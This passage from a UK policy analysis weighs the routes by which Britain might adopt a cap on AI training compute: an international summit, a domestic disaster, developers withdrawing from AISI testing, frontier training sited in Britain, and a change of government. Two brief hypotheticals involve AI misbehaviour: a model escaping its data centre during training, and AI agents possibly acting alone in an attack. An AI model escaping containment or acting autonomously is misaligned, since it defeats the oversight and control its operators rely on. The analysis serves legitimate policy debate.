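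The Manchester summit will most likely produce a declaration that repeats some version of the four principles, perhaps with a shared system for reporting incidents. The declaration would not oblige Britain to stop any training run, but it could help a later treaty, since governments would need common definitions and some practice in exchanging information. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker suggests that his timetable could change dramatically, so he might also act at home before the summit.

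### A disaster in Britain

A grave incident could persuade ministers to accept drawbacks that they now reject. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane in March 1996, Parliament banned most handguns within a year, and a new government banned nearly all the rest by the end of 1997. Parliament can act even faster in an emergency, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020.

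The handgun ban covered the kind of weapon the killer had used, but a compute cap would cover future models, not the existing one that had caused the disaster. If criminals used a commercially available American model to cut off a city's electricity, the government would want to fix the weakness in the grid, catch the attackers and make the developer improve its safeguards. Limiting the next training run would be a much lower priority, particularly if it was taking place in the United States.

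A model's escape from a British data centre during training would be a much stronger argument for a cap. Ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act to stop the run at once, but not to keep it stopped after the emergency had passed. They would then have to let large runs restart or ask Parliament for a lasting power. This is the most direct route to a British cap, but it requires a frontier-scale training run in Britain.

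Investigators would also have to establish what had happened. Six days after the DWP attack, the public still did not know whether AI agents had acted alone. If the cause stayed unclear for months, opponents of a cap could fairly ask how anyone knew that one would have helped. Ministers would be more likely to require faster incident reports, safer test sites and outside checks on containment than a cap, since these measures would be useful whatever the investigation found.

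### Developers stop cooperating with AISI

Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress but is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If the leading developers stopped letting AISI test their models, the main argument against a testing law would disappear, because Britain would no longer have access to lose by offending them. Narayan's condition for considering compulsory tests would also be nearly met.

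Two milder incidents have already happened, and neither led to a law. In 2024, after reports of refusals by developers, MPs asked ministers to name any that had refused. In 2026, the American government made a temporary request that developers withhold new models.

A complete withdrawal would probably lead to a legal right of access, the absence of which is the second of the committee's ten gaps. A cap would become possible only if a developer still refused access after that. Ministers might then use training compute as a substitute for test results and ban the sale in Britain of any untested model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer could escape this limit by cooperating, so it would be a way to press for access rather than a true cap. It would also fail against a company that was willing to leave the British market.

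### Frontier training arrives in Britain

A company might rent enough of a new British data centre to train one of the world's leading models, which would give a domestic cap something to restrict. But nobody has to report a training run, so ministers might not find out. By the time the company was ready to start, it would also have spent billions of pounds on chips, and its investors, its suppliers and the local MP would all oppose a ban.

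Supporters of a cap would therefore do better to raise it while a company still needs the government's help. Ministers could, for example, make a faster grid connection under John Healey's Data Centre Covenant conditional on a promise not to train above a stated number of FLOP without permission. If the company accepted this in return for getting electricity several years earlier, the cap would not need an Act of Parliament. However, it would cover only that site, and a company that wanted to train frontier models could choose another country.

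A more modest condition would suit the government better, because ministers would keep the investment and could say they had dealt with the danger. It could require the company to tell AISI about each large run, keep the model on an isolated network and let inspectors watch. The committee's fourth gap concerns these controls on training and containment. The question is unlikely to be urgent soon, because there is a shortage of power and no known customer for frontier training.

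### A different Parliament

A party could promise a compute cap and win the next general election, which is due by August 2029. The House of Lords does not normally block a bill that carries out a winning party's manifesto. A smaller party could also demand a cap in return for supporting a minority government. None of the main parties has asked for one so far. Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers in its 2024 manifesto but has delayed them, which shows how easily a government can put off a commitment when few voters are pressing for it.

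A change could come sooner from within the Labour Party. Burnham became prime minister without a general election, and within months his government was proposing to inspect AI companies. Another new leader, or a different business secretary, could change policy again. Breese has described the government as unable to agree on how far its rules should go, so a small shift in cabinet opinion may be enough to change policy.

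Backbenchers also have regular chances to press the prime minister. Sobel, Byrne and Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, were among the MPs who met Burnham on 30 November. If they joined enough Labour rebels to threaten an important vote, ministers would look for a concession. The obvious one is compulsory testing, which the head of MI6 supports.
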